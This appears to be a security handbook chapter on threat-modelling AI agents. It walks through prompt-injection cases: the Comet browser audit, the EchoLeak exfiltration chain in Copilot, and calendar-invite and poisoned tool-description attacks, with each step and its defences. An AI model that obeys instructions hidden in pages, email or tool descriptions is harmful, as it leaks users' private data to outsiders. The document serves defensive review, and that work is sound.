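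The AI search company Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet has an assistant that can read the current page, search the user's history and operate the browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes a map with two main zones. The user's computer held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching history let data move between the two. The map suggested that an attacker who could steer the assistant might use those tools to take data from sites where the user was logged in.

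In April 2025 the testers demonstrated that when a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. They built five working attacks from four techniques. Each technique disguised text on the page as something the assistant should obey: directions for summarising, a security check, a system message or a request from the user. In one attack, a trivial change of wording determined whether the assistant detected the fraud, so a reviewer shouldn't count the model's ability to detect fraud as a barrier.

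Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit:

1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different checks for each.
3. Test the system regularly against a collection of known injection techniques.
4. Give the agent only the access it needs, and check what it can actually reach.
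5. Validate and monitor the model's input like any other untrusted input.

The fourth does the most to limit the damage once an attacker has fooled the model, but it's awkward for a browser sold on its ability to act on the user's accounts. Trail of Bits acknowledges elsewhere that running an agent's tools without the user's logins removes much of the convenience.

Perplexity's security lead said the review helped the company close these gaps before launch, but researchers kept finding others. Writing for the rival browser company Brave, Chaikin and Sahib reported another indirect prompt injection flaw in Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) covered attacks on Comet and similar browsers that could reach local files and take over a password vault. A map that treats the user's computer as a single zone has no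 boundary between a web page and those files. The audit also shows why reviewers should ask about missing documents. Staufer and colleagues found no public record of outside testing for Comet at the end of 2025, eight months after Trail of Bits had tested it.

In January 2026 Trail of Bits published a more detailed map for browsers of this kind, with four zones: the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, the outside internet, and the websites the user visits, each separate from the others. The map groups data paths by whether they bring outside text into the conversation, bring in private data from the user's accounts, send data from the conversation back to those accounts, or send it out to the internet.

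The danger depends on which combination of paths the agent has. If it has only the path for outside text, an attacker can feed the user false information. Adding a path out to the internet also lets the attacker steal the conversation, and adding a path from the user's accounts completes Willison's "lethal trifecta". The path back into the accounts covers attacks that his list leaves out, such as one in which the agent silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled.

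This style of map clearly shows where data crosses a boundary and who could exploit the crossing. But each of TRAIL's threat scenarios covers a single connection, so reviewers have to join the scenarios themselves to see a whole attack. They also can't tell from a path on the map whether the model would follow an attacker's instructions.

### Layers

MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, sorts a system's parts into layers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, defines seven:

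1. Foundation models.
2. Data operations, such as databases and search indexes.
3. Agent frameworks, the software used to build the agent.
4. Deployment infrastructure, the machines and services it runs on.
5. Evaluation and observability, which includes tests and logs.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the others.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and one another.

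Reviewers assign each component to a layer, go through a list of threats for that layer, and then look for attacks that cross layers. For example, an attacker might break into the infrastructure, corrupt the agent's stored data, and so affect the next version of the model. Finally, reviewers rank the threats, plan defences and keep watching for new threats.

The list makes people consider parts they might not think to draw, such as logs that expose private data. But it isn't always clear where a part belongs. Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7, while Leath and Huang put the agent's ability to run tools in layer 3 in one passage and in layer 4 in another. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, needed its own rule for changes to a tool's description, which could fall in layer 7, 3 or 2 depending on what they affected. Two teams could therefore file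 the same weakness under different layers. The layers also don't show the order in which an attack moves through them.

Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into a program that scans an agent's code. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats in a sample agent in about three seconds. It also connected several minor gaps into one route from a user's message to commands on the host computer, with no permission check in between. So far the scanner covers only layers 1 to 3, because it reads code. It would probably miss a control page left open to the internet, which is one of the three cases the plumbing firm chose.

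### Snapshots of one moment

Bazinska and colleagues isolate a single model decision. At step *t*, the model *m* receives a context Cₜ and produces an output Oₜ = m(Cₜ). The surrounding software runs any tool call and builds the next context. The model keeps nothing between steps, so Cₜ contains everything that can influence this decision.

A "threat snapshot" records the agent's purpose, what it is doing at a given moment, the full context, how the attacker's text enters, and what the attacker wants. For live testing, it also includes a way to insert an attack and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matches the attacker's goal. A team reviewing the design on paper can leave out those last two items.

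For the plumbing firm, the team might take one snapshot just after the assistant has opened a stranger's message and searched the old mail for a matching job. When the team lists everything in the context, it may notice that the search also returned another customer's address and alarm code, which a diagram with an arrow labelled "search results" could easily leave out.

The method reveals little about what happens outside the moment a snapshot captures. Bazinska and colleagues note that a snapshot can show the effect of a poisoned document but not how likely the system is to retrieve it.

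Reviewers can cover longer attacks with a chain of snapshots. In one example from the paper, one agent researches companies online and another trades shares based on its reports. The first snapshot covers a web page that corrupts a report, and the second covers the report that triggers a purchase. Bazinska and colleagues suggest using the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the risk to the whole system, since other attacks might also work. The lowest score could overstate the risk from this particular route, though. If each step independently worked half the time, both would work only a quarter of the time.

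The three styles would draw attention to different problems at the plumbing firm:

| Style | What the team might notice | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust zones and data paths | A stranger's message and the whole mail archive meet in one conversation that can send email | The add-on's description, if nobody counted it as a data path |
| Layers | Nobody has checked who can open the supplier's control page | The order in which an attack would move from the inbox to an outgoing reply |
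| Snapshots | Another customer's alarm code is in the context when the assistant writes a reply | The control page, which an attacker could use without fooling the model |

A small team can start by mapping zones and data paths, since an attack is easiest to follow along a data path. It can then go through the seven layers to look for missing parts, and use snapshots only for the few moments when the model has both untrusted text and something worth stealing.

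### Translating a case by function

SecurityWeek reported a case in which an attacker sent someone a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. The person didn't have to accept the invitation for the attack to work. When they asked ChatGPT to help them prepare for the day, it read the invitation, searched their email for sensitive information and sent it to the attacker.

To translate the case to its own design, the team replaces each named feature with the job it did in the attack. The calendar let an outsider leave text for the agent without anyone's approval, because nobody had to accept the invitation. The request for help with the day was an ordinary task that brought the text into the context. The inbox held private data that the agent could read during the same task, and email was the way to send that data out. The team can now ask whether any outside content reaches its own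 agent without a person's approval, and what private data and ways to send data out the agent has when it reads that content.

The plumbing firm's assistant doesn't read a calendar, but a customer can type anything into the notes on the booking form. If those notes reach the job records, an attacker can use them in the same way as the calendar invitation.

Research on Google's Gemini assistants supports this kind of translation. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks that arrived by email, calendar invitation or shared document, and rates them as similarly likely by each route. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* nevertheless presents the calendar as a new route for an attack previously limited to email. A team that had asked about outside content in general would already have covered calendar invitations.

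The translated question should keep every condition that the original attack needed, including the private data and a way to send it out. If the question is too general, the team learns very little from the answer. For example, the answer to "Can outsiders influence the agent?" is yes for almost every useful agent.

### How the map goes out of date

A system can change while every box and arrow on the team's map of it stays correct. Microsoft describes an attack pattern in which a finance team connects its agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approves the connection without a separate security review. Later, someone adds hidden instructions to the service's tool description but leaves its name and visible summary unchanged. In some configurations, the agent starts using the new description without anyone approving it. The next time an analyst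 asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent also sends the service a summary of unpaid invoices. To catch this change, the team would need a dated copy of the description and a named person responsible for checking it.

The supplier can also switch models without changing the drawing of the design. Bazinska and colleagues ran the same 210 attacks against 34 models and found that how secure a model was compared with the others depended on the kind of task. After a switch, any note that "the model would probably refuse" no longer has evidence behind it, even if the new model is generally better.

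Somebody has to notice new tools and permissions, because they change the drawing of the system. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) recommends keeping at least the trust zones, the possible attackers, the connections between zones, and the assumptions that security depends on up to date while a system is still developing. A new component belongs in an existing zone only if someone who gained access to another part of that zone would automatically gain access to it too. For each new connection, the team asks whether it crosses a boundary, what controls it, and whether it gives anyone new access.

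Suppose the supplier now connects the plumbing firm's assistant to the office calendar so it can offer customers appointments. The calendar is a new source of content on the map, and anyone who can send the firm an invitation may be able to write to it.

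## Tracing an attack through the design step by step

With the map and a published attack in front of them, the reviewers can go through the attack one step at a time. They do the same five things for every step, even when somebody is sure that it could never work on their system:

1. Write down the step's precondition in general terms, without the original product's names.
2. Find the place on their own map where that precondition could hold.
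3. Name the control that would stop the step there, or write "none".
4. Cite evidence that the control exists and is on.
5. Record a verdict.

Finding the evidence usually takes longest. Good evidence is dated and can be checked again later, such as a setting on the live system, a few lines of code or a log entry. A colleague's memory or a sales brochure is only a hint about where to look. Auditors who certify agents under AIUC-1, a security and safety standard, ask for similar evidence. One example, described in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), is the configuration that lists which services and tools an agent may reach. Having that configuration on file doesn't settle whether the design blocks the attack, because the configuration may allow the step being checked.

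There are four verdicts:

- *Possible*: the precondition holds and nothing would stop the step.
- *Blocked*: something other than a model's decision stops the step, or the design lacks the part that the step needs, and the team has evidence.
- *Blocked only by the model's judgement*: the step fails only if a model recognises the attack or declines to go along with it.
- *Unknown*: nobody in the room can show which of the others applies.

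The two "blocked" verdicts follow Microsoft's (2025) distinction between deterministic and probabilistic defences. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. Examples are instructions to the model and classifiers, which are separate models that screen incoming text for attacks. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does, for example because the agent's account has no access to the file. A person's approval is harder to classify, and should count as "blocked" only if code enforces it and the person sees enough to notice the attack.

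A deterministic defence can still miss a case, and it will miss that case every time. EchoLeak, the example below, got past a link filter and a list of approved websites. Marking a step "blocked" therefore requires evidence that the defence stops that exact step.

After the first blocked step, the reviewers trace the remaining steps as if that control had failed. Otherwise nobody will know whether anything else would stop the attack if someone later changes the control. Microsoft similarly assumes that some injections will succeed, and designs its products to keep those injections from harming customers.

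### EchoLeak and a company mail assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email and files. An outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the steps from public accounts.

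The plumbing firm's assistant is a poor match for this attack because it can email strangers directly. Suppose instead that an architecture practice has an assistant that answers staff questions using their mailboxes and the project files. It shows answers in a browser window and can't send email.

| EchoLeak step | Precondition | The practice's design | Control and evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
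| 1. An outsider's email gets past a filter for hostile instructions | Outsiders can put text where the assistant searches | Any staff mailbox | The supplier's classifier. The settings page shows that it is on | Blocked only by the model's judgement |
| 2. Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question about internal work | Outside mail and internal files can be in the same context | One search covers both | None. The log of a question from last week shows both together | Possible |
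| 3. The model obeys the email and puts private data into a web address | The model can write web addresses in its answers | Answers often link to drawings | Standing instructions to ignore commands in emails. The team has a copy | Blocked only by the model's judgement |
| 4. The address survives a filter that removes outside links | The filter misses some way of writing a link | The supplier's link filter | The supplier describes the filter, but nobody has seen which formats it covers | Unknown |
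| 5. The window loads an image from the address, so nobody has to click | The window loads images automatically | It does so to show floor plans | None. A developer demonstrated it | Possible |
| 6. The request goes out through an approved site | An approved site will fetch any address it receives | The only approved site is the practice's image server | The live policy lists that one server, and its code returns only stored files | Blocked |
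| 7. The answer doesn't mention the email | The model decides which sources to name | The same | None. Three old answers name no sources | Possible |

Three steps are possible, two are blocked only by the model's judgement, one is unknown and one is blocked. We can't tell from this count whether the practice is safe. One blocked step stops a route if the attacker needs every step of it, and here the approved-site step stops the version that needs no click. But Reddy and Gujral point out that the data could already leave after the link step if the employee clicked the link. On that route the practice has no blocked step, only two controls that depend on a model's judgement and a filter that nobody has examined.

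The team might write these findings:

- Anyone who can email a member of staff can put text in front of the model alongside project files. Only the judgement of the classifier and the model would prevent the model from obeying it.
- Nobody knows whether the link filter removes every kind of outside link. If it doesn't, one click by an employee could send project data to a stranger.
- The list of approved image sites is the only firm barrier to the no-click version. Adding a site that fetches addresses on request would remove it.
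- Staff can't tell when an answer draws on an outsider's email.

The finding about approved sites is worth recording even though the control works, because whoever later adds a site to the list will probably be trying to fix a missing picture and may not consider the security risk.

Before relying on a control, Schneider recommends asking whether someone could bypass it, whether it could be configured wrongly, and whether an attacker who knows about it could adapt. At the practice, somebody might ask whether the list of approved sites also applies in the assistant's phone app. If nobody knows, the only "blocked" entry in the table becomes "unknown".

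### Why the whole chain matters

A reviewer who examined the parts of an assistant like Copilot separately could reasonably have approved all of them. In Schneider's example of such a review, access to the mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval stage filters its inputs, only authorised users can reach the model, and the tools have permission checks. A stranger's text can still travel from the mailbox into an answer and cause the browser to send data out. Schneider writes that such attacks "move the system through legitimate states" until its security fails.

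The link filter missed a format that it should have caught, and a careful test of the filter alone might have found the gap. The approved site is a better example of a problem that appears only when components are combined. It was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web addresses to prepare previews, which is useful and fairly harmless in a chat program. But it could be used to send out stolen data because Copilot's window could call it with an address that the model had written. A reviewer had to know about both products to see the danger.

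Systems with several agents have more of these combinations. In the talk *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, Schneider describes an imaginary customer service department with four agents. One reads customers' messages, one looks up information, one changes accounts and moves money, and one supervises. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The agent that reads messages passes it on, the agent that handles money carries it out, and the supervisor logs the change as legitimate because every message followed the agreed protocol. A review of the money-handling agent alone would probably list its input as "internal", but tracing the attack shows that any member of the public can write that input.

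The talk includes questions to ask wherever data passes from one part of an agent to another. Can retrieved text reach the place where the agent takes its instructions? Can a tool's unchecked output end up in permanent memory? Can an agent that reads messages from the public control the most powerful agent? The questions are good, but the checklist counts any answer except "yes" as a gap, and "yes" is the dangerous answer to these three. A team that copies the list should write the safe answer beside each question.

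### Attack-defence trees

The practice's table lists seven steps in a row, although the data could leave in two ways. An attack tree represents this better. The attacker's goal is at the top, and below it are the things that the attacker needs. An "and" joins things that the attacker needs together, while an "or" joins alternatives, any one of which will do. An attack-defence tree also attaches each defence to the step that it would hinder. For the practice it might look like this:

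- **Goal: an outsider obtains project data.** The attacker needs all of these:
  - The outsider's text and the project files are in the same context (no defence)
  - The model obeys the text (classifier and standing instructions: model's judgement)
  - The data leaves, by *either* of these routes:
    - An employee clicks a link (link filter: unknown)
    - The window loads an image through an approved site (list of approved sites: blocked)

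The list of approved sites blocks only one of the two routes. Keeping outside mail and project files apart would block both, because each route depends on having them together.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses these trees early in design, when there may be no running system to test. Its example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and making the records unavailable. They divide each route into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, which is the attack itself. They count the impact only once because it belongs to the goal at the top of the tree.

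Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step by how easy it is to exploit, taking the score from a similar software flaw that has been scored publicly. The highest possible score is 3.89, for a step that an attacker can carry out over a network, under ordinary conditions, with no privileges and no help from a user. A set of alternatives gets the highest score among them, because the attacker will choose the easiest, while a set of requirements that must all be met gets the lowest, because the hardest one sets the limit. A whole route needs both its preconditions and its execution, so its score is the lower of those two.

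They then compare defences before anyone has built them. These are their results for prompt injection, with costs on a scale from 1 (a minor change by one engineer) to 4 (a programme across the whole organisation):

| What the designers strengthen | Preconditions | Execution | Whole route | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
| One major precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
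| All preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| All preconditions, plus a person who approves high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Adding human approval is the most expensive change in the table, and it doesn't lower the route's score once the designers have strengthened all the preconditions. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a practical advantage because it shows designers where a second change would only duplicate a reduction they already have, but they would still consider approval as a last resort for dangerous medical actions.

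The scores depend heavily on how someone drew the tree. In this tree, an attacker must first compromise the channel that carries prompts, for instance with a stolen login, malware on a user's computer or an intercepted connection. The EchoLeak attacker only had to send an email. A team that copied the tree for a mail assistant would wrongly conclude that stronger logins protect it from attacks like EchoLeak, which don't involve logging in. The scoring is also coarse, and most routes in the study have the same overall severity, 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi advise readers to look at how scores change and where the defences go, rather than at the absolute numbers.

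### What several imperfect checks are worth together

Reviewers often find several imperfect checks along one route, but they can multiply the failure rates only if the checks fail independently. Suppose that a classifier screens incoming email, the model has been trained to resist injections, a second model reviews each answer, and each check misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks, so ten of 10,000 hostile emails get through. But if all three miss the same 1,000 emails, then 1,000 get through, as many as with a single check.

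The chance that checks A, B and C all miss an attack is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where P(B | A) is the chance that B misses an attack that A has already missed. If each check misses 10% of attacks, that chance is 10% when the checks are independent and 100% when they all miss the same attacks. Assuming independence can therefore give a figure that is far too low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time and, if independent, all fail together once in ten billion.

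Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Together they let through 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors had been independent. Combining one judge with 174 fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the second judge, but the rules and the judge together missed only 1.3%, about what independent errors would produce. A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it would add to other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed.

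Overlapping failures are an old problem in engineering. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem. Some attacks may also be hard for every check to catch. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the association between failures in one set of defences to how easily the undefended model would produce each forbidden behaviour. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. If difficulty explains much of the overlap, buying the second judge from a different company will help less than a team might hope. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), it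 is still an open question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

Stacking defences does help, though. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised email. Combining the defences made success much rarer, even though the contestants knew how they worked. One reason may be that controlling the assistant and evading the detectors were conflicting demands. The attacks that the detectors caught were much more likely to control the assistant than the ones they missed. About 29,000 distinct messages made the assistant try to send the email, but only about 3,000 of them also escaped detection.

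A real attacker needs only one such message and can keep trying. Failure rates from a fixed set of attacks are therefore a poor guide to how often someone working against these particular checks would succeed, and that rate could exceed even the 10% in the example. Yang's test had no such attacker, yet the fixed rules missed 52.9% of the actions in one unfamiliar collection.

In the trace, the team can note what each check reads and how it decides. If the checks that block the attack all rely on a model to recognise hostile text, the verdict is still "blocked only by the model's judgement", however many there are. A limit on where data can go should have its own line, because clever wording alone doesn't get past it.

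### Controls that do not depend on the model's judgement

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences rely on current language models. They suggest building agents that can do less. Once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to do this:

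| Pattern | How it limits an attacker | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Designers must foresee every useful action |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | It can't change its plan because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns something as limited as yes or no | The task must split into independent pieces |
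| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads untrusted text, and the planner passes on its results without seeing them | The planner may struggle to plan around content that it can't see |
| Code-then-execute | The model first writes a program, which then calls the tools and uses models without tools to read untrusted text | The program must allow for everything the task might need |
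| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer can't take account of details in the request |

The researchers judged how large the drawbacks would be but didn't measure them. For some jobs, they expect the drawbacks to be small. In one case study, an email and calendar assistant, a fixed plan should rarely hinder the work, since a stranger's email shouldn't determine what the assistant does next. But a fixed plan protects only the choice of actions, so an attacker's email could still change what the assistant writes in a reply.

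A fixed plan alone would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack needed no unusual action. Copilot was going to search the mail and write an answer anyway, and that answer carried the data out. A team that only wrote "we use plan-then-execute" in the control column would have missed this.

The architecture practice could instead keep outside mail separate from project files. Reddy and Gujral recommend answering from internal sources by default and including outside mail only when the user asks for it. They write that EchoLeak would then fail by design, but in their table of defences they mark this measure as failing against the no-click leak. They ran no experiments that could show which is right. The claim in their text seems right as long as outsiders can't write to anything the system treats as internal.

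This separation would make some ordinary work harder. An architect who wants to know whether a client's latest request fits the agreed budget needs the client's email and the budget file together. The practice could allow that on request and have code strip every link and image from the answer. The architect would have to open the drawings by hand, but the answer would contain no address for the browser to contact.

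David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's. Reviewers can apply this at the retrieval step by asking what they would let the sender of the email do. The practice wouldn't let a stranger search its project files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them after reading a stranger's email.

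Asking the user to confirm each action keeps more of the assistant's usefulness, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect users to find this fairly easy on a desktop computer and much harder through a voice interface. Even a careful user could miss data that an attacker has hidden in a reply using invisible characters.

How much usefulness to give up depends mainly on what an attacker could gain. The newest models resist most known injections, so a team might reasonably accept "blocked only by the model's judgement" where the worst outcome is a misleading newsletter summary. Accepting that would be much harder to defend for an agent that can pay invoices. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

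## Running the review as a tabletop exercise

The people who know how an agent works tend to know different parts of it, so it usually makes sense for them to trace an attack together in one room. Security teams already have a format for such meetings, the tabletop exercise. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the setting as informal and stress-free, with a facilitator who moves the scenario forward by giving updates on what has happened.

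A design walkthrough can use the same format, but people's answers are weaker evidence. If the facilitator of a tabletop exercise asks who would switch the assistant off and nobody answers, the team has found a real gap, because the exercise tests what those people would do. If the facilitator of a walkthrough asks whether the assistant can send mail without approval and everyone says no, the team has learned only what its members believe. A walkthrough therefore needs stricter rules of evidence than a tabletop exercise.

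### CISA's two AI exercises

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024. The first, on June 13, lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Participants came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. They worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA kept the details of the incident private at the time, as is usual. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an AI incident.

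Scale AI hosted the second exercise, in which participants tried out a draft playbook. Participants included companies that were starting to use AI in the critical infrastructure they run. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, according to CISA. The finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* explains how CISA's partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do after receiving it.

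The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* concern response procedures, incident plans and information sharing, so neither exercise was a design review. A company could have done very well in both while running an agent that any stranger could steer. It is also hard to tell how well anyone did, because CISA's announcements quote praise from many participants but give no results.

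### Adapting the standard format to half a day

In NIST's guide to exercises, Grance and colleagues recommend having a facilitator lead the session and a data collector take notes, both of whom know the plan under discussion thoroughly. It typically lasts two to eight hours, and organisers start planning at least a month ahead. Afterwards the participants hold a short debrief, and the organisers write a report using criteria they chose before the session.

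A design session needs a facilitator and a note-taker too, and neither should be the person who built the agent. The plumbing firm from the earlier examples might invite these people as well:

| Role | Who comes | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | An engineer from the supplier, by video | Shows settings, logs and code |
| Operator | The office manager | Knows how staff really use the assistant, and what they have switched off |
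| Security | A consultant hired for the day | Challenges each claim that a control works |
| Safety | The senior gas engineer | Asks who could get hurt, including when the assistant makes a mistake with no attacker involved |
| Product owner | The owner of the firm | Decides how much usefulness to give up and which risks to accept |

Grance and colleagues advise running separate exercises for senior and operational staff at first, because their responsibilities differ. A small firm can't easily do that, and its owner needs to hear the discussion. But an office manager may not want to admit in front of the owner that approvals have been turned off since March. So the facilitator can phone each participant a few days before the exercise and ask what is wrong with the map.

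NIST's guide suggests that if organisers send the participants' guide in advance, they send it about a week ahead, because people forget it if it arrives much earlier and may not read it if it arrives much later. The participants' guide normally includes the scenario. For a design session, it's better to leave out the attack and send only the map and a list of the settings and logs to bring. The builder then has time to get access to them but no reason to prepare a defence against one particular attack. On the day, people sit apart from their usual colleagues, which NIST's guide recommends to encourage independent thinking.

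The firm has chosen three cases, so its morning could look like this:

| Time | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Corrects the map and agrees on the rules |
| 9:20 | Traces the email that an assistant stores and later obeys, at about eight minutes a step |
| 10:20 | Traces the control page left open to the internet |
| 10:50 | Takes a break |
| 11:05 | Traces the poisoned add-on |
| 11:50 | Goes back to every "unknown" and puts a name and a date beside it |
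| 12:20 | Discusses what took too long and what evidence people should have brought |

The facilitator reveals one precondition at a time, in general terms, such as "an outsider's text stays in a store that the assistant searches later". Everyone writes down a verdict before anyone speaks. If the verdicts differ, the person in the minority explains theirs first, because they may know something the others don't. The group then looks at the evidence and settles on one of the four verdicts. The facilitator waits until after that to explain what happened in the original attack and how the vendor fixed it.

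Anyone may propose that a step is blocked, but the note-taker should record it only after the proposer has shown the evidence to the whole group and someone who neither built nor chose the control has agreed. At the plumbing firm, that person is the consultant. A majority vote isn't enough, because six people can easily be wrong about a setting. If nobody can find the evidence within five minutes, the verdict is "unknown" and the group moves on. A first session will produce a lot of unknowns, so the schedule sets aside half an hour for them.

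### Card games

Some teams use playing cards to start a discussion like this. In Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege* (2009), three to six players draw a diagram of their system and then take turns playing cards that describe threats. A player who can link the card to the system records the threat and scores a point. Otherwise, play moves on. The ace of each suit has no threat printed on it, so the player has to think of one that isn't on any other card. Shostack (2014) explains that the game is meant to draw in people who aren't security specialists, in a supportive and non-threatening way.

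The cards predate today's agents, but several apply well to them. The six of Tampering describes an attacker who can write to a data store the code relies on, and the plumbing firm's archive of old mail is such a store. The eight of Elevation of Privilege describes data that the system checks while the attacker still controls it, then uses on the other side of a trust boundary. A team that applied this card to a coding agent might have found something close to the Codex flaw, in which a privileged second pass trusted a workspace an outsider could influence.

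Newer decks also cover AI. Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game* lists a 2024 version for machine learning. OWASP's Cornucopia game now has a companion deck with one suit for agents and another for language models. Sydseter explains in *Introducing a OWASP Game for threat modeling Agentic AI, Cloud, Devops, Frontend* that players can add these suits to the main deck or swap them for existing ones. Their creators have linked the threats to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's own lists, so a team that draws a worrying card can look for a recorded attack of the same kind.

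A card in either game describes a single threat, so players don't see how an attacker would get from one step to the next. *Backdoors & Breaches*, from Black Hills Information Security, does have a sequence. As *AgentBnB* (2025) describes it, each session has four hidden attack cards, which run from the first break-in to the theft of data, and players respond by choosing procedures. Dice help decide whether a procedure works. Using dice is fine for training people to respond to an incident, but in a design review the group has to find out whether a control works.

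Sydseter reports figures from Admincontrol, the software company where he works, which uses Cornucopia. In anonymous surveys, participants rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5 and the sessions' relevance to their jobs at 4.7. The ratings don't show whether participants find more flaws than they would in an ordinary meeting. The company also compared its short sessions, held for each development cycle of the product, with its large annual ones. Issues from the short sessions took about three months to resolve on average, while some from the annual sessions took nearly three years. Sydseter blames long, infrequent sessions for the delay, but annual sessions may also turn up bigger problems that take longer to fix, and the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Still, a team that can manage only three cases in a morning needn't assume that a week-long session would have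 been better.

### What goes wrong in the room

Builders often defend the design, especially if their manager is listening. CoSN (2025), an American association for school technology leaders, advises facilitators to say at the start that the exercise tests processes rather than individuals, and that nobody will be blamed. The rules of Elevation of Privilege go further by having players read "your code" as "the code we're collectively creating". Asking the builder to play the attacker for a few minutes can also help, since the person who knows a control best often knows its weak points. If an argument drags on, the group can settle it with a question from Microsoft's rules for the game: "Would we take an actionable bug, feature request or design change for that?" Under those rules, a threat can be real even if the answer is no. A firm that bought its agent can't change the code, so it could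 ask instead whether it would change a setting or complain to the supplier.

Participants can also focus too narrowly on the details of the published story. A group that has just heard about a malicious calendar invitation will check its calendar and overlook its booking form. Revealing the general precondition before the story reduces this problem, though it won't help much if half the participants have already read about the attack. Keeping the story short also helps. Grance and colleagues warn that participants given a long, detailed scenario often spend more time dissecting it than working on the objectives. At the end of each case, the facilitator can borrow the idea of the ace and ask for one other route to the same outcome. Microsoft suggests limiting this kind of improvisation to 60 seconds.

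At some point someone will say that the model would refuse. They may have seen it refuse something similar before, but *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) warns that it may not refuse in the next session. The facilitator doesn't need to argue about how good the model is. The note-taker writes "blocked only by the model's judgement", and the facilitator asks what the attacker could do next if the model obeyed just once. Anyone who still thinks the model is reliable enough can propose a live test.

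The fourth problem is spending the whole morning on one vivid case. An email that copies itself from customer to customer is more fun to discuss than a control page with a bad password, although the control page may be easier to attack. The simplest remedy is a clock everyone can see and a sheet of paper for questions to revisit later. A facilitator who expects this problem can start with the dullest case. Games have a similar problem. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Lessons Learned*, a player recalls getting caught up in the details of Elevation of Privilege and misunderstanding what the game was for.

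### Continuing into a response exercise

Once the group judges that a step is possible, it has a believable start for a tabletop exercise. The participants assume that the attack worked, and the facilitator asks what the staff would do. Whoever talks to customers and someone who knows the privacy rules should join at this point. The builder stays to tell the others what they can switch off.

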